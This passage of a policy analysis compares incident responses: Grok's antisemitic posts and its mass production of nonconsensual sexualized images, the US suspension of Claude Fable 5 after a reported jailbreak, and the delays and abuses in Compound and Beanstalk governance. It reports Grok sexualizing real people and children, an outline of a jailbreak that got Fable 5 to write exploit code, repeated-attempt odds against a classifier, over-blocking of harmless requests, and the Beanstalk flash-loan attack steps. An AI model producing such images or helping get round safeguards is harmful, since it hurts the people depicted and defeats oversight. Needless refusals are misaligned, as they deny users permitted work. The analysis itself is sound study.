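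The remedies from May had mixed results. Because xAI had published the prompt, The Verge could report the weekend edit on July 7, the day before the worst posts, and others could see when the line disappeared. But publishing it did not reveal the old instructions, which entered through different code and which xAI disclosed only afterwards.

Stricter review may have stopped further unauthorized edits, since xAI doesn't claim that anyone bypassed it in July. But review can't protect users from a change that the reviewers want, and they evidently missed the side effects of the Monday update.

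The round-the-clock monitoring team should have made the most difference, because the update was released at 11 p.m. But by xAI's own account, staff saw the bad replies only in the morning. Either the replies were still harmless overnight, or the team missed them.

xAI made another repair to Grok 4 a week later. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and sometimes gave that as the answer. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company edited the prompt and published the changes, and Willison picked out a new line requiring answers to come from the model's "independent analysis". This was a quick repair that anyone could inspect. It was also necessary partly because the July 8 posts had outlived their correction. xAI had deleted the old instructions, but the jokes and news about them were still online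 for the next model to find.

### Eleven days of images

In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any image on the site with Grok in one click. Its popularity surged on December 29 and grew much further two days later, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

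The problem was visible almost immediately. On December 31, Copyleaks, which makes software for detecting AI content, saw about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute in the part of Grok's output it was monitoring. Indicator reports that Copyleaks called this estimate conservative.

*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, later gave much larger estimates. Researchers took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, which implies a total of about 3 million in 11 days. After checking software-flagged images by hand, the researchers also found 101 sexualized images of people who were clearly under 18, which implies a total of about 23,000.

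With a random sample of 20,000, the main estimate has a sampling error of less than one percentage point in either direction. The estimate for children is based on only 101 cases, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The AI tool also made errors, scoring 95% on F1, a measure that falls when a classifier misses sexualized images or flags innocent ones.

The definition of a sexualized image matters most here. The researchers counted any photorealistic image of someone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids, which includes an adult's bikini picture of herself and a picture of a person who doesn't exist. They had neither the users' prompts nor the original photographs, so they couldn't tell who had consented or which originals were already sexualized. The number of real people's photographs that Grok sexualized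 without consent must therefore be lower than 3 million, but nobody has shown by how much.

In a separate analysis for The New York Times, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. They ran 525,000 of these through two AI models, one to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. This is compatible with the higher figure, which also covers men and children.

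Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh watched Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or showed someone undressed.

Dividing the two large totals by the days they cover, and multiplying Oh's hourly count by 24, gives these rates:

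| Estimate | Period | Images counted | Total | Per day | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | Sexualized images of anyone | 3.0 million | 273,000 | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 9 days | Sexualized images of women | 1.8 million | 200,000 | 8,300 |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or undressed | 161,000 | 161,000 | 6,700 |

The rise was more sudden than the averages show. Grok posted 311,762 images of every kind in the nine days before December 31, or about 35,000 a day, and nearly 490,000 a day in the next nine days, 14 times as many. Nearly all of the 3 million images must therefore date from December 31 or later, and the peak rate was well above the 11-day average.

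Oh's count is lower, perhaps because she saw only part of the output. According to TechSpot, she also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized. Together, her two figures imply about 190,000 images of all kinds in a day, less than half the daily average in the Times data.

By either of the two larger estimates, Grok generated an average of at least 200,000 sexualized images each day without a correction. OpenAI's flattery problem has no comparable figure because the harm happened in private conversations that outsiders couldn't count.

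### Two partial fixes

X first responded by warning its users, without changing Grok. In early January, its Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

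On January 8 or 9, X limited image creation on the Grok account to paying users. Conger and colleagues give the earlier date and the Center for Countering Digital Hate the later one, possibly because of time zones. The change greatly reduced the number of images, but paying users could still create them. Engadget remarked in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that X had merely turned the abuse into a premium feature.

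On January 14, 16 days after the editing feature became popular, X stopped all users, paying or not, from using the account to edit images of real people to show them in bikinis and similar clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. On January 22, Conger and colleagues reported that people could still make sexual images in Grok's app and on its website.

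Stopping new images also did not remove the old ones. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, people with the image's direct web address could still open it.

### Why X waited

There is no sign that a finished fix was awaiting approval in January. X needed no regulator's permission to restrict the feature. It also did not need to debate what Grok should be allowed to do, because it said it still had "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity, and stopping Grok from undressing people would bring it back in line with that policy. The eventual ban on revealing clothing went further, since it also covered adults who wanted such pictures of themselves, but X could have narrowed it later.

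Part of the delay may have been technical, because engineers had to block the undressing of real people without blocking other edits, and that may have taken several days. But X could have turned off image editing in the meantime. In July xAI had silenced Grok's whole account within 16 hours of a bad update, before explaining publicly what was wrong, and it presumably could still do so six months later.

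A better explanation is that the company gave the problem a low priority. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. None of the three annual risk reports that X had published, as EU law requires, assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the company deliberately removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Her judgment draws partly on allegations in lawsuits. The small team and the gap in the risk reports are more specific evidence that the problem had a low priority.

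The business incentives had also changed since July. The antisemitic posts embarrassed xAI and brought it little benefit, whereas the image feature coincided with record traffic and Musk was promoting it himself. This doesn't prove that anyone chose traffic over safety, but it makes it unlikely that staff were eager to act and were only waiting for approval.

X and xAI didn't answer the Times's questions, and they haven't published an account of their January decisions, as xAI did after the July failure. Someone inside may have proposed an earlier restriction and failed to get it approved. If so, a break-glass exception could have helped only if it had let safety staff suspend the feature without the agreement of the executives who wanted it running, since those executives could already suspend it themselves.

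### The investigations

The UK's communications regulator moved quickly at first. According to Ofcom (2026), it contacted X on Monday, January 5, and gave the company until that Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied on time, and on January 12 Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

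Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before making a significant change to its service, as the Act requires. If X didn't, it skipped a check that might have prevented the harm. January would then be a case of too little procedure before the launch, and there is no evidence of too much procedure afterwards.

X imposed its first restriction around the day of Ofcom's deadline and its second two days after the formal investigation began. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but it can't show how much Ofcom contributed, because several other governments were also investigating and newspapers around the world were covering the story.

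In February Ofcom explained that the Act mostly covers services where users share content with each other or search the web. Images that someone makes privately with a chatbot generally fall outside it unless they are pornographic, and then the main duty is to keep children from seeing them. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. On the same day the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering how they developed and deployed Grok.

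By mid-October 2026, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but hadn't reached even a provisional decision. In its update that month, Ofcom said it would now determine whether X had complied with the law. If it finds a likely breach, it must send X its provisional view and consider the company's reply before making a final decision.

Ofcom got several changes during those months without a ruling. It found that accounts without a verified age could still see some pornography on X, and X closed the gap. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, blocked British users from making or viewing pornographic images in the standalone service. Ofcom also credits its contact with the company for a block on images of real people in revealing clothes in that service. It dates this block to around the start of the investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the Times report that the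 app and website still allowed such images on January 22. The block may have come slightly later, or it may not have worked well.

Other tests also cast doubt on how complete the repairs were. Reuters found Grok still making sexualized images of people even when users told it that the subjects hadn't consented, according to *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, 2026, *X continues to host CSAM content*). Outsiders need to keep testing a model after a company announces a restriction to know whether the restriction holds.

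The European Commission opened its investigation on January 26, 2026, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms. Vergnolle described it as still unresolved on December 3. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that the Commission had by then fined only three companies under that law. One was X, which was fined €120 million, but that can't have settled the Grok case, which was still open. Critics call the Commission too hesitant. The Commission answers that it needs careful proof because its decisions must survive in court. Ofcom gives much the same reason for taking months.

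That is a good reason to punish a company slowly, since a wrong finding would be unfair and a weak one might be overturned on appeal. But this caution does little to help the people in the pictures. Most of the images counted in the estimates already existed before Ofcom opened a formal case, and during those days only X and xAI could have stopped them.

An EU ban on AI tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent took effect in early December 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that removing such content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Vergnolle doubts that another rule was the best answer. In her view, the Digital Services Act already obliged X to assess and reduce Grok's risks, and ten months after opening its case the Commission still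 hadn't ruled on whether X had done so.

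## Claude Fable 5: suspended the same day, restored after 19 days

British and EU regulators spent most of 2026 investigating Grok without reaching a decision. The US government moved much faster against Claude Fable 5 that June. On the day it complained to Anthropic about the model, it issued an order that led the company to switch the model off worldwide. Anthropic needed the government's approval to restore it.

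Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards to block the use of those abilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending software against attack.

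| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The department lets approved organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws its controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The controls lasted 18 days, and users went without Fable 5 for 19.

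### Why everyone lost access

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter and imposed the requirement "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's account in NewsTimes (2026). The requirement applied to everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

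Anthropic couldn't identify those people, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its older ones running. A billing address doesn't show a customer's citizenship, and hundreds of employees of different nationalities may share one business account. Because the order took effect immediately, the company had no time to build identity checks.

A narrower order for Mythos 5 was probably possible from the start, because Anthropic already knew which organizations were using it. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for a list of organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and the department may have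 needed the two weeks to vet them. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because officials could check the listed organizations but not the general public.

### What the Amazon researchers reported

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House on June 12.

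Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had done nothing special. Anthropic gave the same tasks to its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. A jailbreak that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones that weaker models would miss. To rule that out, someone would have to test the technique on software whose flaws only a model like Mythos 5 can detect. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

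The government's account was much more alarming. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relies heavily on unnamed officials, reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If that was true, anyone with a Claude account could have gained access to those abilities.

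### The government's reasons

Lutnick didn't explain in his June 12 letter why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal provisions he cited. One covers exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. He didn't identify any such use of the models, or explain why a rule about those countries should apply to all foreigners. In his June 26 letter, he mentioned "diversion risks", roughly the danger that the models would reach the wrong people, and said safeguards were now good enough for trusted partners.

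Officials gave fuller reasons outside the letters. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote on June 13 that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also relays a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

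A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Part of this fits Sacks's account. Amodei may have declined to withdraw the model because he thought the evidence was weak, and officials could easily have taken that as a refusal to deal with the problem. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence.

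In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached this view only after the order. If it made an assessment before June 12, that would be the best evidence for the government's case, but it doesn't seem to be public.

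### What outsiders could check

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16, so lawyers could study his authority for the order. Judging the danger was much harder. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. Her opinion is valuable because she is an established expert who had read the report, although Anthropic chose her as a reviewer.

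More than 100 security experts and technology executives, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could also find software flaws and that the order was depriving defenders of the best tools. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* pointed out at the time that nobody had confirmed how severe the jailbreak was. Two weeks into the suspension, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), still called the jailbreak's severity contested.

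Someone with the Amazon report could have repeated Anthropic's tests on GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, but not on Fable 5, which was offline. The limited evidence available favors Anthropic on the flaws that Amazon found, but it is still unclear whether the technique could have done more.

### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic says its new safety classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. It says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

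Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, but even a small error rate matters when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose programmers send ten million harmless requests a day and attackers send 100 that use the technique. A classifier that stops 99 of the attacks but wrongly flags one extra harmless request in a hundred will interrupt 100,000 harmless requests, about 1,000 for every attack it stops. That could be justified if each attack would otherwise shut down a hospital, but not if the attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

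Users complained about Fable 5's filters before the suspension. In launch week, a writer's question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so a programmer usually gets a somewhat worse answer. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests, so an attacker may still get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's safeguards also stop the request. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the new filter added little security for the work it interrupted. The filter makes more sense if the government was right and the technique could have reached abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

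The classifier was meant to restore Fable 5's intended behavior. The technique had unlocked something that the model's safeguards were supposed to block as a precaution, and the classifier blocked it again. But in a longer document on the safeguards, Anthropic lists debugging and repairing known flaws among the uses that its classifiers aren't intended to block, so the extra interruptions moved the model away from its intended behavior. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier over the following weeks.

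### How long the finished fix waited

Anthropic hasn't published the date the classifier was ready, and the government doesn't seem to have either. Without that date, outsiders can't tell how much of the suspension was procedural delay, meaning time a finished fix spent waiting for clearance.

The known dates only loosely limit how long Anthropic waited for approval of the classifier. CAISI tested the classifier before the controls ended on June 30, so it must have existed in at least a testable form by then. The wait would have been ten days if Anthropic finished it on June 20, but only one if it finished on June 29. Some of that time may have gone into finding and fixing faults in the classifier, which is useful work even while a model is offline. After clearance, Anthropic took only a day to restore Fable 5 on its own services, though customers on outside cloud platforms had to wait longer.

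The order may have slowed the repair. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, and Lutnick didn't exempt them for Mythos 5 until June 26. If any of them normally worked on the safeguards, they couldn't test a fix on the affected model.

If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was harmless, Fable 5 didn't need a correction, and the whole suspension was due to a false alarm. That loss is larger than the loss from procedural delay, and approving the classifier faster would have prevented only part of it.

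### Stopping and restarting

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 on its own authority. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Kessler said that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licenses. Restoring Fable 5 the ordinary way, through a license, would therefore have involved more approval than stopping it. Lutnick eventually withdrew the license requirement instead.

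Anthropic also had to satisfy officials who had published no standard. Sacks had said the company needed to patch the jailbreak, but Lutnick's June 12 letter included no test for restoring the models and no deadline for a decision. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it wasn't clear what had changed officials' minds. The classifier can't fully explain the change, because the government also removed the controls on Mythos 5, and the fix Anthropic described was for Fable 5.

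Anthropic's promises about future models may also have influenced the decision to restore access. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing models. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it would give officials early access to its most advanced models and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and may have been glad to do more. Still, a company whose best public model is offline is in a poor position to refuse, and an official who can delay the restart can ask for things unrelated to the fault.

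There is a good argument for making a model easier to stop than to restart. The government can reverse a suspension but not a cyberattack on a hospital or a power company. The developer also has a commercial reason to play down the danger. If officials had to prove their case before acting, the model would stay available while they gathered evidence.

That argument justifies stopping the model quickly, but not keeping it offline indefinitely. The government loses little by keeping a model offline too long and would take much of the blame for restoring one too early, so officials have little reason to hurry without a deadline. Outsiders can't challenge evidence that officials keep private. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Courts offered no quick remedy.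 The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting its technology, and one company sued on that ground on June 23, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

### What the suspension may have gained and lost

If the jailbreak did give the public access to Mythos 5's abilities, the suspension limited the exposure to three days. Without the suspension, Fable 5 would have stayed vulnerable until the new classifier was ready, perhaps for two weeks or more. Once the classifier was ready, keeping the model offline added much less protection.

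If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claims, the suspension protected almost nobody, because attackers could get the same help from other models. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They still had Opus 4.8, so most of them lost only Fable 5's advantages over it. The organizations using Mythos 5 for defense probably lost more, since no public model could fully replace it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws they would have found in those two weeks.

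One person familiar with the events told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, OpenAI held back the full public release of its GPT-5.6 models, apparently because of what happened to Fable 5. More caution before a release may be a benefit, but companies that have seen a rival lose its main product over a reported jailbreak also have less reason to tell the government about their own jailbreaks.

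Instead of suspending Fable 5, Anthropic could perhaps have sent all programming work to Opus 4.8 for a few days and kept Fable 5 available for everything else, since Fable 5 could already pass individual requests to Opus 4.8. The published accounts don't mention either side proposing this. Given what officials had heard on June 12, a suspension of a few days was defensible, but eighteen days without published evidence or a stated condition for lifting the controls is much harder to defend.

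### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that developers and governments had no shared way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
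- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Evaluators add the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators can raise the result, for instance if no fix will be available soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

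Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now be CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

In terms of the scale, the two sides disagreed about how much capability Amazon's technique added. It added none according to Anthropic, which would make the jailbreak CJS-0. It added a great deal according to the administration, which would raise the score sharply. People can test this by checking whether the jailbroken Fable 5 could do anything that other available models couldn't, though the scale alone can't settle who was right.

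An assessment of a jailbreak is more credible if it doesn't come from the developer. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from several companies. CNAS's four criteria overlap with Anthropic's but also include whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or throughout a long task that the model carries out by itself. That matters for hacking, which usually takes many steps.

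When jailbreaks are scored against what is already available, companies whose models share a dangerous ability can also each say that their own jailbreak adds nothing, even though the public would be safer if all of them fixed the problem. The method works well for deciding whether to single out one model in an emergency, but badly for deciding how much risk to allow from the whole industry.

Anthropic promised to begin putting preliminary mitigations in place immediately after confirming that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class on the scale. A severity score could therefore trigger an emergency exception, but the promise still allows delay before confirmation. The company's example is also extreme, a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. To speed up the steps before confirmation, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch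 the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it invited outside researchers to submit what they found in Fable 5.

In late November 2026, almost five months after Fable 5's return, Anthropic still called the scale an early draft on its page. No government or other developer appears to have formally adopted it by then.

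## Compound, Beanstalk and CrowdStrike: emergency changes in software

Nobody has published how long the finished fix for Fable 5 waited for approval. Such waits are easier to measure in some other software. Compound and Beanstalk ran on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly and that records the time of every vote and payment. The security company CrowdStrike has published the timing of its worst failure to the minute. Compound lost money because a repair had to wait a week. Beanstalk lost nearly everything because an emergency rule let a thief skip the wait. CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers through an update channel it had built for speed.

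### Compound: a week for every change

Compound lends digital currency through programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Some people deposit money to earn interest, others borrow it, and both receive a reward in COMP, Compound's token. Holders of COMP vote on changes to the programs, so no company can change them alone.

Any change to Compound takes at least seven days. According to Compound's documentation, a proposal has a two-day review period and a three-day vote. If it passes, it spends two more days in a "timelock" before anyone can put it into effect. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the process was meant to stop anyone from forcing through malicious code and to move Compound Labs, which first wrote the programs, out of its central role. The timelock also gives users who dislike an approved change time to withdraw their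 money.

Voters had slowed the process themselves when they approved an earlier proposal, published on the voting site Tally. It lengthened the review from almost nothing to two days and the vote from 2.63 days to three. Supporters wanted to give developers more time to look for errors in new code.

Proposal 62 went through the longer process, and nobody found the error in it. The proposal, which allowed separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers, passed by 729,781 votes to none. In two places the new code had ">" where it needed ">=", according to a comment quoted in CryptoSlate's *How the tiniest of errors resulted in an $80 million loss*. As a result, some users could claim far more COMP than they had earned.

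| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 21 | A developer submits Proposal 62 |
| September 29 | Proposal 62 takes effect and the overpayments begin |
| Hours later | Another member submits Proposal 63, which would halt all rewards |
| By about October 2 | Proposal 64, a proper repair, is ready |
| About October 3 | Someone moves another 200,000 or so COMP into the faulty program |
| October 6 | The author of Proposal 63 cancels it |
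| October 8 or 9 | Proposal 64 takes effect |

Proposal 64's submission date is calculated from the seven-day minimum. Sources differ by a day on when the proposal took effect, possibly because of time zones.

Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, wrote on the first night that "there are no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution" (NewsBTC quotes his post). Compound did have an emergency role, the Pause Guardian, which a few trusted community members controlled jointly. It could immediately suspend four functions, including new borrowing, but it could not suspend reward payments.

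### What the wait cost

The community newsletter Compound Digest gave a final count in *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). Users had wrongly claimed and then returned 163,000 COMP, another 130,000 could have been wrongly claimed but wasn't, and about 200,000 was still missing. COMP traded at around $300, so the missing tokens were worth about $60 million and the total at risk was nearly $150 million. Depositors' money was never in danger. The loss fell on all COMP holders, because the extra tokens in circulation diluted their share.

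The wait for approval didn't cause all of the losses. Within hours of the update, some users had unusually large rewards waiting for them, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021), and NewsBTC soon mentioned a single transaction reportedly worth nearly $30 million. Even a quick approval would probably have come too late for the earliest claims. The final total doesn't separate those from later claims, but a proposal to stop the payments was ready within hours, so anything users claimed after that was paid out while the fix awaited approval.

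The last part of the loss is the easiest to attribute to the delay. The faulty program drew its tokens from a reservoir, and anyone could trigger a refill. Rekt's *Compound*, an account from a site that chronicles cryptocurrency losses, says the team knew this and could only hope that nobody else would notice. After three and a half days someone triggered a refill, which sent another $68.8 million to the program. A developer known as Banteg soon counted $22 million of it as claimed. By then the proper repair was written, and only the procedural rules were delaying it.

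By Banteg's count, users wrongly claimed at least $22 million while a correction was pending. The permanent loss from the delay may be smaller, since the published totals don't show which tokens people later returned. This is still the clearest case of procedural delay causing a loss.

The review still had some value. Proposal 63 would have stopped the overpayments but also broken other services that automatically collected COMP for their customers. Some voters opposed it for that reason, and its author withdrew it even though about 87% of the votes were in favor. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without breaking those services. According to Tally's newsletter, some opponents thought uninterrupted service mattered more than the remaining money. An emergency team acting alone might have settled this disagreement about values without noticing it.

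Still, if someone had been able to suspend rewards on the first night, Compound's voters could have examined the proper repair without losing money every day. The other services would have failed for a while, but resuming payments is much easier than recovering money from thousands of strangers.

### A week to undo a mistake

After the bug, a member of Compound's forum suggested a rollback mechanism that the community could trigger if a proposal proved faulty. Compound evidently still had no such mechanism in August 2022, when Proposal 117 changed how the protocol obtained prices and froze its market in ether, Ethereum's currency. The Defiant's *Compound ETH Market Frozen Due to Upgrade Bug* valued that market at $800 million and noted that the update had passed three audits.

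An hour later, the firm GFX Labs proposed going back to the previous version (ForkLog). That version had already passed a vote and had been working until that day, but the proposal still had to go through the seven-day process. For about a week, users couldn't withdraw their ether. The security firm OpenZeppelin, which advises Compound, said no funds were at risk. But in a later analysis, quoted by Boardroom, it wrote that the process "added a great deal of friction when attempting to revert the upgrade".

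A long review gives people time to find errors in a new version. There is much less to find when the change only restores last week's version, so the same seven days protected Compound less. The wait had some use, since prices had moved in the meantime and some borrowers risked losing their collateral as soon as the market reopened. But an engineer could have checked for that in hours, and the danger grew the longer Compound waited.

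A public waiting period can also expose the flaw. Anyone could read a proposed Compound repair for seven days before it took effect, and a skilled attacker might work out from it what was broken. OpenZeppelin faced this problem in February 2022 with a flaw in a Compound market that held about $88 million. In the worst case, an attacker could have roughly halved what existing depositors got back. OpenZeppelin privately asked TrustToken, the company behind the currency in that market, to patch its own software. TrustToken heard the details at 7 a.m. and released a patch at about 10 p.m. the same day, and nobody lost money. OpenZeppelin could legitimately bypass the vote only because the flaw involved another company's software.

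### Beanstalk: borrowed votes

In its newsletter on the Compound bug, Tally suggested a fast track for urgent proposals, with a much shorter delay but a higher share of the vote required. Beanstalk already had a similar rule, or adopted one within six months. Beanstalk issued BEAN, a digital coin meant to stay at one dollar. People who deposited money in Beanstalk received votes on changes to its programs, and a proposal normally had to wait about seven days. A function called emergencyCommit could carry out a proposal after one day if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

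The attacker could use a flash loan to reach the two-thirds threshold, which looks stricter than the ordinary process because few factions can win that share of a vote. A flash loan is one that the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction fails and the money never leaves the lender. The lender takes almost no risk, so it will lend enormous sums to strangers without collateral.

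The theft, on April 17, 2022, went as follows:

1. The attacker deposited some BEAN, which gave them the right to submit a proposal. Its code transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.
2. They waited the required 24 hours.
3. They took out flash loans of about $1 billion, by the estimate in LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*.
4. They deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk and received more than two-thirds of all votes.
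5. They called emergencyCommit. The proposal was old enough and had enough votes, so the program carried it out.
6. They withdrew their deposit, repaid the loans and kept the rest.

Beanstalk lost about $182 million and the attacker gained about $76 million, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*. Merkle Science's *Hack Track* puts the attacker's share at 24,930 ether, while The Chain Bulletin's *Beanstalk Farms Loses $182M Following Exploit* gives 24,830 ether, worth around $80 million. The fall of BEAN to far below a dollar presumably explains part of the gap between the loss and the gain.

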